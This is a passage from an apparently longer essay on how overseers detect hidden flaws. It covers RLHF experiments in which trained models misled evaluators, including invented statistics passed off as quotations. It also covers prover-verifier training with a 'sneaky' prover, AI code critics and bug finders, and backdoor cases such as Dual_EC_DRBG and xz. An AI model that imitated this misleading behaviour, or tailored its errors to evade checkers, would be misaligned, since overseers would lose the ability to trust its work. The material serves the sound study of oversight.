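### Security flaws in a web application

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment with code in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*. They hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

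An overseer who cannot tell real vulnerability reports from false ones gains little from a longer list of them. But if a report includes a working attack, the overseer can run it and see whether it exposes a stranger's data. When people miss a vulnerability of this kind, it is usually because they didn't find the attack, since most would recognize the break-in if they saw it.

Companies' own records of code reviews cannot replace such experiments, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

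### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

The people who inserted errors for the *BMJ*'s reviewers to find weren't trying to exploit the reviewers' habits. AI training can produce errors that fit those habits more closely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a sample of a language model's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. The training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain errors, the training can reward outputs that contain them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after this training.

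In the programming part, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, judged programs written by a model with seven billion parameters. They had ten minutes per program to decide whether it solved a stated problem. They could write and run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests that came with its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, which people had written without a time limit.

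Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate the raters. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. They therefore rewarded a program during training for passing the two simplest official tests. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

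In the reading part, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model built from ratings of such arguments, and another with one built from general preferences between chatbot answers.

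| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The share of wrong answers accepted covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change. The training barely affected how often the models were right. Evaluators in the second row ended up doing worse than chance, which would produce a wrong verdict half the time. The programming result is the least certain statistically because it depends on ten people. Nine of them made more errors after the training, and the average increase was only just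 significant (p = 0.049).

The programmers failed despite spending slightly more time on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540 for the original model's) and writing slightly more, and more varied, tests for them. The trained model's wrong programs could still pass all three to five of these tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's own tests revealed errors only in the original model's program. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading.

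This is mostly a search gap, because an official test that the program failed would have exposed the error to any evaluator who could work out the correct output. Working it out may have been an obstacle, though. People can check small inputs by hand, but computing the correct output for a list of 10,000 numbers is laborious without a second program. Evaluators who preferred simple tests may have been avoiding inputs on which they would have had a verdict gap. After the training they approved more wrong programs with 75% confidence, rather than with 100%, which suggests that they knew their tests were limited.

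In the reading task, many evaluators cannot have looked at the relevant part of the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 *tokens*, or word pieces, which take most readers around a quarter of an hour, and evaluators used all of their three minutes with both versions of the model. Other mistakes were closer to a verdict gap. The trained model supported one wrong answer with invented economic statistics, presented as a quotation from the passage. The evaluator read the statistics and commented that they showed the answer was correct, although checking the quotation against the passage would have exposed it. Some of the trained model's arguments also contained errors about cause and effect that were subtler than the original model's. After the training, evaluators approved more wrong answers with full confidence.

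### Faults in the training itself

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the training for the reading task had withheld the information needed to answer correctly. The training program cut each story after a few hundred tokens, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. This training can teach a model to be persuasive but can hardly teach it to be correct.

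Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. At first they reproduced the original pattern: predicted ratings rose while accuracy slipped. The model had learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

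They then withheld the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. The missing stories therefore explain most of the failure to improve, while the slight decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or how it answered.

Wen's team replied that people with little time cannot check long texts either, and that the limit on information was part of the design. However, the 2024 paper did not mention this limit and presented its training as standard practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but concludes that the experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

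The programming task had milder faults. A 384-token limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the same limit on program length may have pushed the model towards dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any part of the study with people.

The acceptance rates in the table therefore remain valid measurements of how people judged those outputs. The new findings instead weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the result depends heavily on what the reward can detect. An AI system that learns to pass two simple tests may write flawed programs that pass them, and a person who runs similar tests will approve those programs.

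### Training solutions to be checkable

Developers can also reward a model for work that a weaker checker can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with grade-school math word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They call a solution *legible* if a reader can check it thoroughly enough to notice any errors.

Researchers first trained a model solely to reach correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways in one solution, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

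Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger prover practices two roles. As the *helpful* prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the *sneaky* prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
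3. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

The aim is to approximate completeness and soundness, the two requirements for interactive proofs. A verifier that has seen many convincing wrong solutions should be harder to fool, and a helpful prover that has to satisfy it should write clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefit too by having 75 raters make almost 16,000 judgements with the same 45-second limit. The raters saw similar numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and did not learn whether their verdicts were right. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly with each round of the prover's training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. No person had rated solutions during training, so a small model was a usable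 substitute for hurried human readers.

The method worked when the verifier standing in for human checkers had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, the prover's text degenerated into repetitive phrases. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were difficult to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

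The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people judged its solutions with a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Practice could not, because it should have improved their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

One of the sneaky solutions shows the kind of error the raters faced. Two people are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons and concludes that each person pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75. Every other step is sound. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the error once someone points to the division, so a rater who misses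 it in 45 seconds has failed to look for it or to find it, but could judge it if shown.

### The cost of checkable solutions

The helpful prover was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call such a loss a *legibility tax*. If it were unavoidable, developers would have to choose between a more capable model and one whose work people can check. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that it was avoidable, because they had forced the model to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it.

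Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, gave the two jobs to separate models. A *solver* is trained only to reach correct answers. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's final answer. On a similar set of word problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. A single model trained in the older way, to do both jobs at once, was right 22.3% of the time. The models were small and old by the standards of 2026. Kim and Lee note that part of the original tax may have arisen because their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

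If the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps its answer has to write up a wrong solution. Kim and Lee's training penalizes the translator for making such a solution convincing, so ideally the translation would make mistakes easier to notice. Like Kirchner and colleagues' method, this training requires problems with known answers, and the translator must then generalize to problems whose answers nobody has. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test them on human readers, so it is unclear whether people benefit.

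A readable solution mainly helps with a search gap, because the reader has less text to search and can follow each step. It can help with a verdict gap only if it also gives the reader knowledge they lack and can check.

### Errors that somebody could recognize

All of these experiments needed an answer key. The *BMJ*'s researchers inserted the errors themselves, people without a time limit determined the answers to the reading questions and wrote the programming tests, and the word problems had known answers. The results therefore cover errors that were beyond the participants under the experimental conditions, but not errors that nobody could have recognized, because the experimenters would have scored approval of such work as correct.

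Experimenters often restrict the checker to create a gap in ability between the checker and the author of the work. Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues limited the checker's time, and some debate experiments withhold the text under discussion from human judges. A time limit doesn't simulate missing knowledge well. The rater with 45 seconds for the paint problem knows how to divide and would probably find the error in five minutes, while an overseer who reads a proof in an unfamiliar field may have a month and still not know whether a step is valid. Methods that help the hurried rater may therefore not help this overseer.

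Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. Making that comparison without a time limit would show how detection falls as the work moves further beyond the checker's skill. Applying that trend to work beyond the best human experts would still be an extrapolation.

Adding one small step to these experiments would separate the two gaps. After someone approves faulty work, the experimenter could point to the faulty part, without saying it is wrong, and ask for a second verdict. A *BMJ* reviewer could reread the sentence on randomization, and a programmer could see one input on which the program fails and the resulting output. Anyone who then recognizes the error had only failed to look or to find it, while anyone who still considers the work sound has a verdict gap. None of the experiments described here included this step, so they show how often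 people approve flawed work but give only indirect evidence of how often a verdict gap is the cause.

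## Experiments with AI systems as checkers and bug finders

People who miss errors for lack of time or knowledge can ask an AI system to look for them. Whether this closes the gap depends on what the system reports. A helper that supplies a trigger, such as the year 2100 for the leap-year program, closes a search gap even if the overseer does not trust it. But if the helper reports only that the 82-year-old's dose is too high, the overseer still has a verdict gap, now about the helper's criticism instead of the program's output, because deciding whether to believe the criticism takes much the same medical knowledge as judging the dose.

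A criticism without a trigger can still be useful if it points to something the overseer can look up, such as the guideline's line about weak kidneys. Even a warning with no details is some evidence of a flaw if the helper has a good record on similar work, though someone must have known the right answers to establish that record.

### Critics that comment on code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports an early large experiment with AI critics, in which OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family to comment on faulty Python code. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors tested their bugs on an existing critic and were supposed to keep those it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the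 researchers used the rankings to train the new critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

Contractors from the same pool also reviewed code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, then because they lacked knowledge, such as of a particular software library, and lastly because some bugs were hard to spot.

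CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of writing their own from scratch, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented or trivial bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. The contractors could therefore recognize some of the false claims, but not all of them.

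The raters who scored these critiques had a description of the real bug, which an overseer of new work does not have. Raters agreed with each other less when they had no such description, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

In a test closer to that situation, CriticGPT examined answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of these cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some raters may also have believed a false criticism, since nobody had an answer key.

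A critic's comment on code can come close to giving an input that triggers the bug. In one example, a program should open only files in the folder `/safedir`, and it checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name would pass this check. An overseer who does not follow the objection can put a file in a folder called `/safedir2` and see whether the program opens it.

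### Judging the criticism

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether a model detects that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the actual flaw. It used five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. On difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o distinguished correct from flawed solutions about as well as the best models tested, but was much worse at identifying the error. Such a checker can correctly flag a solution as flawed but direct the overseer to the wrong part of it.

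A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 programs worked, and experts found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the right conclusion. When other experts tried to identify the fault in arguments of this kind, they named the same fault as the reference only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of these faults may be inherently ambiguous.

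The experts did far better when they could test the work by running it. Programmers who rejected a program had to supply an input on which it failed, and their verdicts matched the answer key 98% of the time. Clinicians who judged GPT-4's answers to hard medical questions matched the key 58% of the time, although they spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet. The comparison is imperfect because the exam questions assumed American practice and most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, so some of their apparent errors may be disagreements with American practice.

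Models newer than those of early 2025 still make false criticisms that the reader has to sort out. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could read the supplementary files and run the submitted code, and they made at most five criticisms per paper.

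The scientists considered 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Correct AI criticisms tended to be more important than the best human's. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's.

Some of an AI reviewer's mistakes are easier for a paper's author to spot than others. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction, which anyone can look up.

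A more frequent complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know the field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. An outsider can confirm that the details are missing and still not know whether this is a fault. Even when two specialists independently judged whether a criticism was correct, they disagreed on 14% of 908 criticisms, which is about the share of GPT-5.2's criticisms that the scientists considered wrong.

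### Concerns that no test can settle

AI reviewers did worst on text that no existing tool can check for correctness. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied *instruction files*, which tell AI coding agents in ordinary prose how to work on a software project, such as which commands to run. A compiler can reject faulty code, but no comparable tool can establish whether a rule in an instruction file is true, up to date or necessary.

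Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 proposed changes, after checking that the concerns were well founded. They then gave the same changes and the full project to three AI reviewers:

| AI reviewer | Model | Human concerns it also raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |

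Together, the three reviewers raised 6.9% of the concerns. On ordinary code, single tools recover 20% to 32% of such concerns, according to another evaluation that Yang and colleagues cite. The lack of an oracle explains only part of the reviewers' low rate. They found only one of 146 concerns that a rule was trivial or of little value, which no test can settle. But they also missed all 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project, many of which a search of the project could have confirmed.

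The scoring was strict, since an AI reviewer had to raise the same concern as a person had, in the same direction. Effort also mattered, as about a third of Codex's reviews were short dismissals. The scores measured only matches with concerns people had happened to raise, so low scores do not imply that the AI reviewers' other comments were wrong. Some were wrong, though, as when OpenCode praised an instruction file for its correct folder structure even though the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

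### Bug finders that run their own tests

An AI reviewer can sometimes test a flaw it suspects. In Kim and colleagues' study, one reviewer noticed that a paper's code passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking whether the solver could handle it. The reviewer ran that step on an unsuitable matrix and got an error. The paper's authors can repeat this run without trusting the reviewer, but the error does not show that their own calculations ever produced such a matrix.

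Mozilla has used both approaches to find bugs in its Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its early attempts used models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and report vulnerabilities, but these produced too many false alarms for wide use. Newer AI agents write a test for each suspected bug, run it on the browser, and discard any they cannot reproduce.

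In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla bugs that Claude had found in Firefox. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes how short test cases let its engineers confirm each bug quickly and begin fixing within hours. Anthropic had checked the first reports by hand, but Mozilla encouraged it to send all its findings in bulk, including crashes that might have no effect on security. This arrangement works because a bad report wastes little more than the time it takes to run its test case. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), 22 of the 112 reports led to entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, known as CVEs. Most of the others were real but less serious bugs.

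Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing tools. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. One test case is a tiny web page whose table grows by more than 65,535 rows. The browser stored a related number in 16 bits, which cannot hold anything larger, and fuzzers had missed the error for years. Two other bugs were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla's engineers could recognize all of these failures once they had the tests, so the difficulty had been finding the bugs.

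A machine can often also check whether a reported bug is real. The tool AddressSanitizer monitors the browser while it runs and reports illegal uses of memory. Mozilla classifies certain memory errors as high severity without requiring proof that an attacker could exploit them.

Judging even a working test may require knowing a convention. Firefox runs web pages in a *sandbox*, a restricted process that should keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. To test whether an attacker could get out, the AI system is allowed to alter Firefox's code, as long as the altered part runs only inside the sandbox. These tests assume that a malicious page has already taken over the sandboxed process, and someone who does not know this might dismiss the result as rigged.

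### Bug reports at the curl project

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations, have dealt with AI-written reports of both kinds. They call reports *slop* when they look plausible but have no substance. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, about 20% of the reports in 2025 were AI slop, and by early July only about 5% had identified real vulnerabilities.

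Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyzed a slop report that made up a faulty function, a crash and debugger output. The report seemed to contain what a maintainer looks for, but only a run that the maintainers could repeat would have been reliable evidence.

LWN reported that Stenberg tried requiring reporters to disclose AI use, banning reporters and publicly shaming them before curl stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026. The reports then improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16% by April, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. Stenberg lists as one improvement that newer AI tools can build *reproducers*, files or scripts that make the failure happen again. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), the reports were typically accurate but much too wordy.

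But each report still took the maintainers hours to days. They had to understand it and decide whether the bug endangered anyone, which a reproducer often does not settle. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November, with reproducers. The maintainers' verdicts were:

- five vulnerabilities
- 36 ordinary bugs
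- three that were not bugs at all
- one report that had the problem backwards.

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% met curl's recently raised standard for a vulnerability. A reproducer shows how curl behaves, but someone still has to decide whether that behavior is wrong. One report got the problem backwards and recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. An overseer who could not judge the code might have accepted that change.

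Cheap searches can therefore leave people with many findings to judge. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would have cost $128,000, at 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding. The curl maintainers have since asked for help with their own backlog. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that they now want low- and medium-severity reports made in public so that anyone can help assess them.

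### Blind spots that checkers share

On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no further vulnerabilities to report in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that the security company Aisle found six more within days. Aisle benefits from this account, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, also credits its AI tools and engineers with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year. When a bug finder reports nothing, the code may still have vulnerabilities that it missed.

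Adding checkers helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose a fraction *s* of flaws lies in a blind spot that all the checkers share, and each checker independently misses any other flaw with probability *r*. Then *k* checkers all miss a flaw with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *s* is 20% and *r* is 12.5%, a single checker misses 30% of flaws. If five such checkers missed flaws independently, all five would miss the same flaw 0.24% of the time. With the shared blind spot, all five miss about 20% of flaws, and adding more checkers can't bring this below 20%.

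The problem is worse when the checker is the same model that wrote the work. An author usually corrects the errors it notices, so the flaws that reach the checker are mostly ones the author could not see. A checker with the same blind spots will approve many of them. However, shared blind spots don't make a trigger weaker evidence of a flaw, even when a copy of the author finds it.

Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how similar AI reviewers are in what they notice. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms on average. If AI reviewers missed criticisms independently, three of them would together raise about 61%, but they raised only 46%. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism far more often than two people did (21% of all pairs of criticisms, compared with about 3%). This is partly because the human reviews were about twice as long, which leaves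 more pairs that don't match. For Yang and colleagues' three reviewers, assuming independence gives 8%, close to the 6.9% they found, so their main problem was that each noticed little.

The overlap produces duplicate reports. According to etn.se's *New problem*, maintainers of curl and HAProxy, another open-source project, can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

Agreement between models can also mislead. One of Yang and colleagues' instruction files named Java 21 as the current version with long-term support, and a human reviewer had confirmed this. Codex and Claude Code, which use models from different companies, both recommended changing it to Java 25. Yang and colleagues call this an invention, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the models had probably checked an old file against later facts. Either way, the second model's agreement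 did not independently confirm the first model's recommendation.

### AI verifiers of an open problem

An AI system may write a mathematical proof that nobody has translated into a form a proof assistant can check. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records what happens when other AI systems judge such proofs. The system in the paper worked on an open problem about two people who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The question is what fraction of the bits the adversary can erase before one person can no longer learn the other's message. For the best possible scheme, mathematicians know only that the limit lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

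In three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, the system produced 12 proof attempts presented as complete. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each attempt, and the system would accept a proof only if all three models approved it. Gemini approved three attempts that put the limit at 2/3, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete", but GPT rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. Gemini had written ten of the 12 attempts, so at least one of the proofs it approved was its own.

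The rule that all three must approve had a hidden defect. In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude returned an error or no usable answer, and the system recorded this as a rejection. The final result in those cases looked the same as a unanimous rejection, but the panel was sound only because it would have rejected any proof, including a correct one.

The system also saved useful results, or *lemmas*, from both proofs and reviews for use in later attempts. Of the 93 lemmas, 24 came from criticisms of rejected proofs. For example, one reviewer pointed out that a calculation gives 4/9, not 5/8, and the system stored this as a lemma without recording that it refuted a faulty argument. About 12% of the answers that later provers got from the lemma library cited at least one lemma taken from a criticism. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm.

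No expert has judged the three proofs that Gemini approved, so the only evidence against them is GPT's rejection. Xu and colleagues also did not compare their results with repeated reviews by a single model, so they cannot tell whether asking Gemini a second time would have worked as well as asking GPT.

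## How hidden flaws in real programs and data analyses were proved

In real cases, unlike experiments with planted errors, nobody knows in advance what the flaw is, so someone has to find it and then convince others that it exists. The cases below differ in who noticed the flaw, what the evidence was, how much skill others needed to confirm it, and whether the evidence showed that the flaw was deliberate.

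### The Pentium division error

In June 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that his computers' count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that he took four months to find the cause. He searched about 3,000 lines of his own code and found a real fault in his compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. He thought this was the cause until October, when a Pentium and an older Intel 486 gave different sums for the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). He traced the error to one pair of primes, and then to the division 1/824,633,702,441.

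He then ruled out other explanations one at a time. The error also occurred in another programming language and in a spreadsheet, so the compiler was not the cause. It occurred on a Pentium with a different manufacturer's circuit board and on a display model in an office supply store, but not on a 486 with the same type of data connection. It disappeared when he switched off the part of the chip that does division.

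The Pentium's division flaw was far easier to confirm than to find. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes how Tim Coe worked out a model of the chip's division method from faulty reciprocals that another user had reported. The model predicted an especially large error for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, and Coe tested this on a Pentium at a computer store. The correct result is about 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374. Anyone can check the error, without trusting Coe or knowing how the chip works, by multiplying the chip's full result by 3,145,727. The product is 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

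Intel estimated that about one in 8.77 billion random divisions went wrong. A tester would therefore need to run about 26 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Nicely's project ran for months on several machines, so it did enough divisions to hit an error, and it recalculated values that other mathematicians had already published, so he could check its results.

On November 2, nine days after Nicely first called Intel, a manager told him that his analysis was essentially correct. Intel had already noticed the error in its own tests. Intel and IBM then published opposing studies of how much the error mattered. Nicely was closer to Intel's view and thought software faults were at least 1,000 times as likely as the error to spoil a user's results. Intel announced a full recall in December and put the cost at $475 million.

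Anyone could confirm the faulty division in seconds, but it did not reveal why the chip was wrong, and the account of the cause took 30 years to correct. Intel said a script error had left five entries out of a table that the chip uses for division. According to an analysis of the chip itself, *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), 16 entries were missing because the designers had made a mathematical mistake in defining the table, and 11 of the gaps had no effect. Both explanations describe an honest error.

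### Dual_EC_DRBG: proof that a secret key could exist

Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that calculates with points on an *elliptic curve*. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the original point and the result is infeasible.

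The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and at each step it computes

*r* = φ(*sP*),

where φ takes the first coordinate of a point. It outputs φ(*rQ*) with 16 bits removed, then replaces *s* with φ(*rP*).

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that some number *e* must satisfy *eQ* = *P*, because the number of points on the curve is prime. Someone who knows *e* can predict the generator:

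1. They take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives them a list of candidates for the point *rQ*.
2. They multiply each candidate by *e*. For the right one, *e* · *rQ* = *rP*.
3. The first coordinate of *rP* is the generator's next secret number, which determines all later outputs. Comparing the predictions with the next real output shows which candidate was right.

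A user sees nothing unusual, however often they run the generator, because a number that someone else can predict looks like any other random number.

If someone published *e*, anyone with suitable software could quickly verify it by multiplying *Q* by it and comparing the result with *P*, but calculating *e* from the two points is infeasible. Shumow and Ferguson instead proved that whoever chose the points could have kept *e* as a key. Following their proof takes some algebra, but any reader of the standard could confirm their other objection, that it did not state where *Q* came from. NIST acknowledged in slides from 2013 that the points came from the generator's designers at the National Security Agency (NSA), and that the generator is secure if *P* and *Q* are random. The designers could have derived *Q* by a public procedure that left them no control over the result, and users could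 then have checked the derivation.

According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, patent filings by the company Certicom show that it already knew of the backdoor by 2005. One application, which included examples of how to exploit the backdoor, became public in July 2006, a month after the standard. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that the security company RSA, which had made the generator the default in one of its products, did not warn developers against it until September 2013. By then the NSA faced public allegations of having inserted the backdoor.

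The mathematics cannot show whether the NSA kept *e*, and Shumow and Ferguson did not allege that anyone had planted a backdoor. Evidence of intent must come from the history of the standard. *Dual EC* (2015), which calls the generator "a standardized back door", traces the NSA's control over the standards bodies and describes how the generator escaped changes that would have destroyed the backdoor. This history makes an accident hard to believe, but the case rests on documents and on who had influence, and nobody outside the NSA has ever produced the key.

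### The xz backdoor: half a second at login

xz compresses files, and on several versions of Linux the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library. In March 2024, the database developer Andres Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that recent releases of xz contained a backdoor. He wrote in the report that he is not a security researcher.

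Freund had noticed over several weeks that logins used a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was issuing warnings. A login attempt with a nonexistent user name took 0.8 seconds with the new compression library and 0.3 seconds without it. He recorded which instructions the processor executed with the suspect code active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two runs diverged. He traced the difference to library code that took over a function the login program uses to check keys. He also found that the published release contained a line missing from the project's public source code.

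When Freund published this, he had not worked out what an intruder would have to send. Researchers who took the code apart later found that it accepts commands only from the holder of a particular private key, so no outsider could have demonstrated a break-in on an unmodified copy. But the overseer did not need to know what input would trigger the code to reject the release, because a file-compression library has no legitimate reason to intercept login checks.

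Finding the backdoor took considerable skill, but others could easily check some of the evidence. Freund gave two short commands that start the login program with slightly different settings. On his machine, one took about half a second and the other about a hundredth of a second. Running these commands could confirm only a strange delay, which could have had an innocent cause. To confirm a backdoor, people had to read the code or rely on someone who could. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script that checks whether a computer is likely to be affected.

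Here the code itself is strong evidence of sabotage, since nobody adds code that intercepts logins to a compression library by mistake, but it does not identify the saboteur. Freund reasoned that the developer who had added the code either was directly involved or had lost control of their computer. He thought the second explanation less likely because the developer had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists.

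xz is ordinary code that a specialist can read, unlike the neural networks that Goldwasser and colleagues proved can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspector. But somebody needed a reason to read it, and they got one from a slow step that the backdoor did not need.

### Swapped labels in the Duke cancer trials

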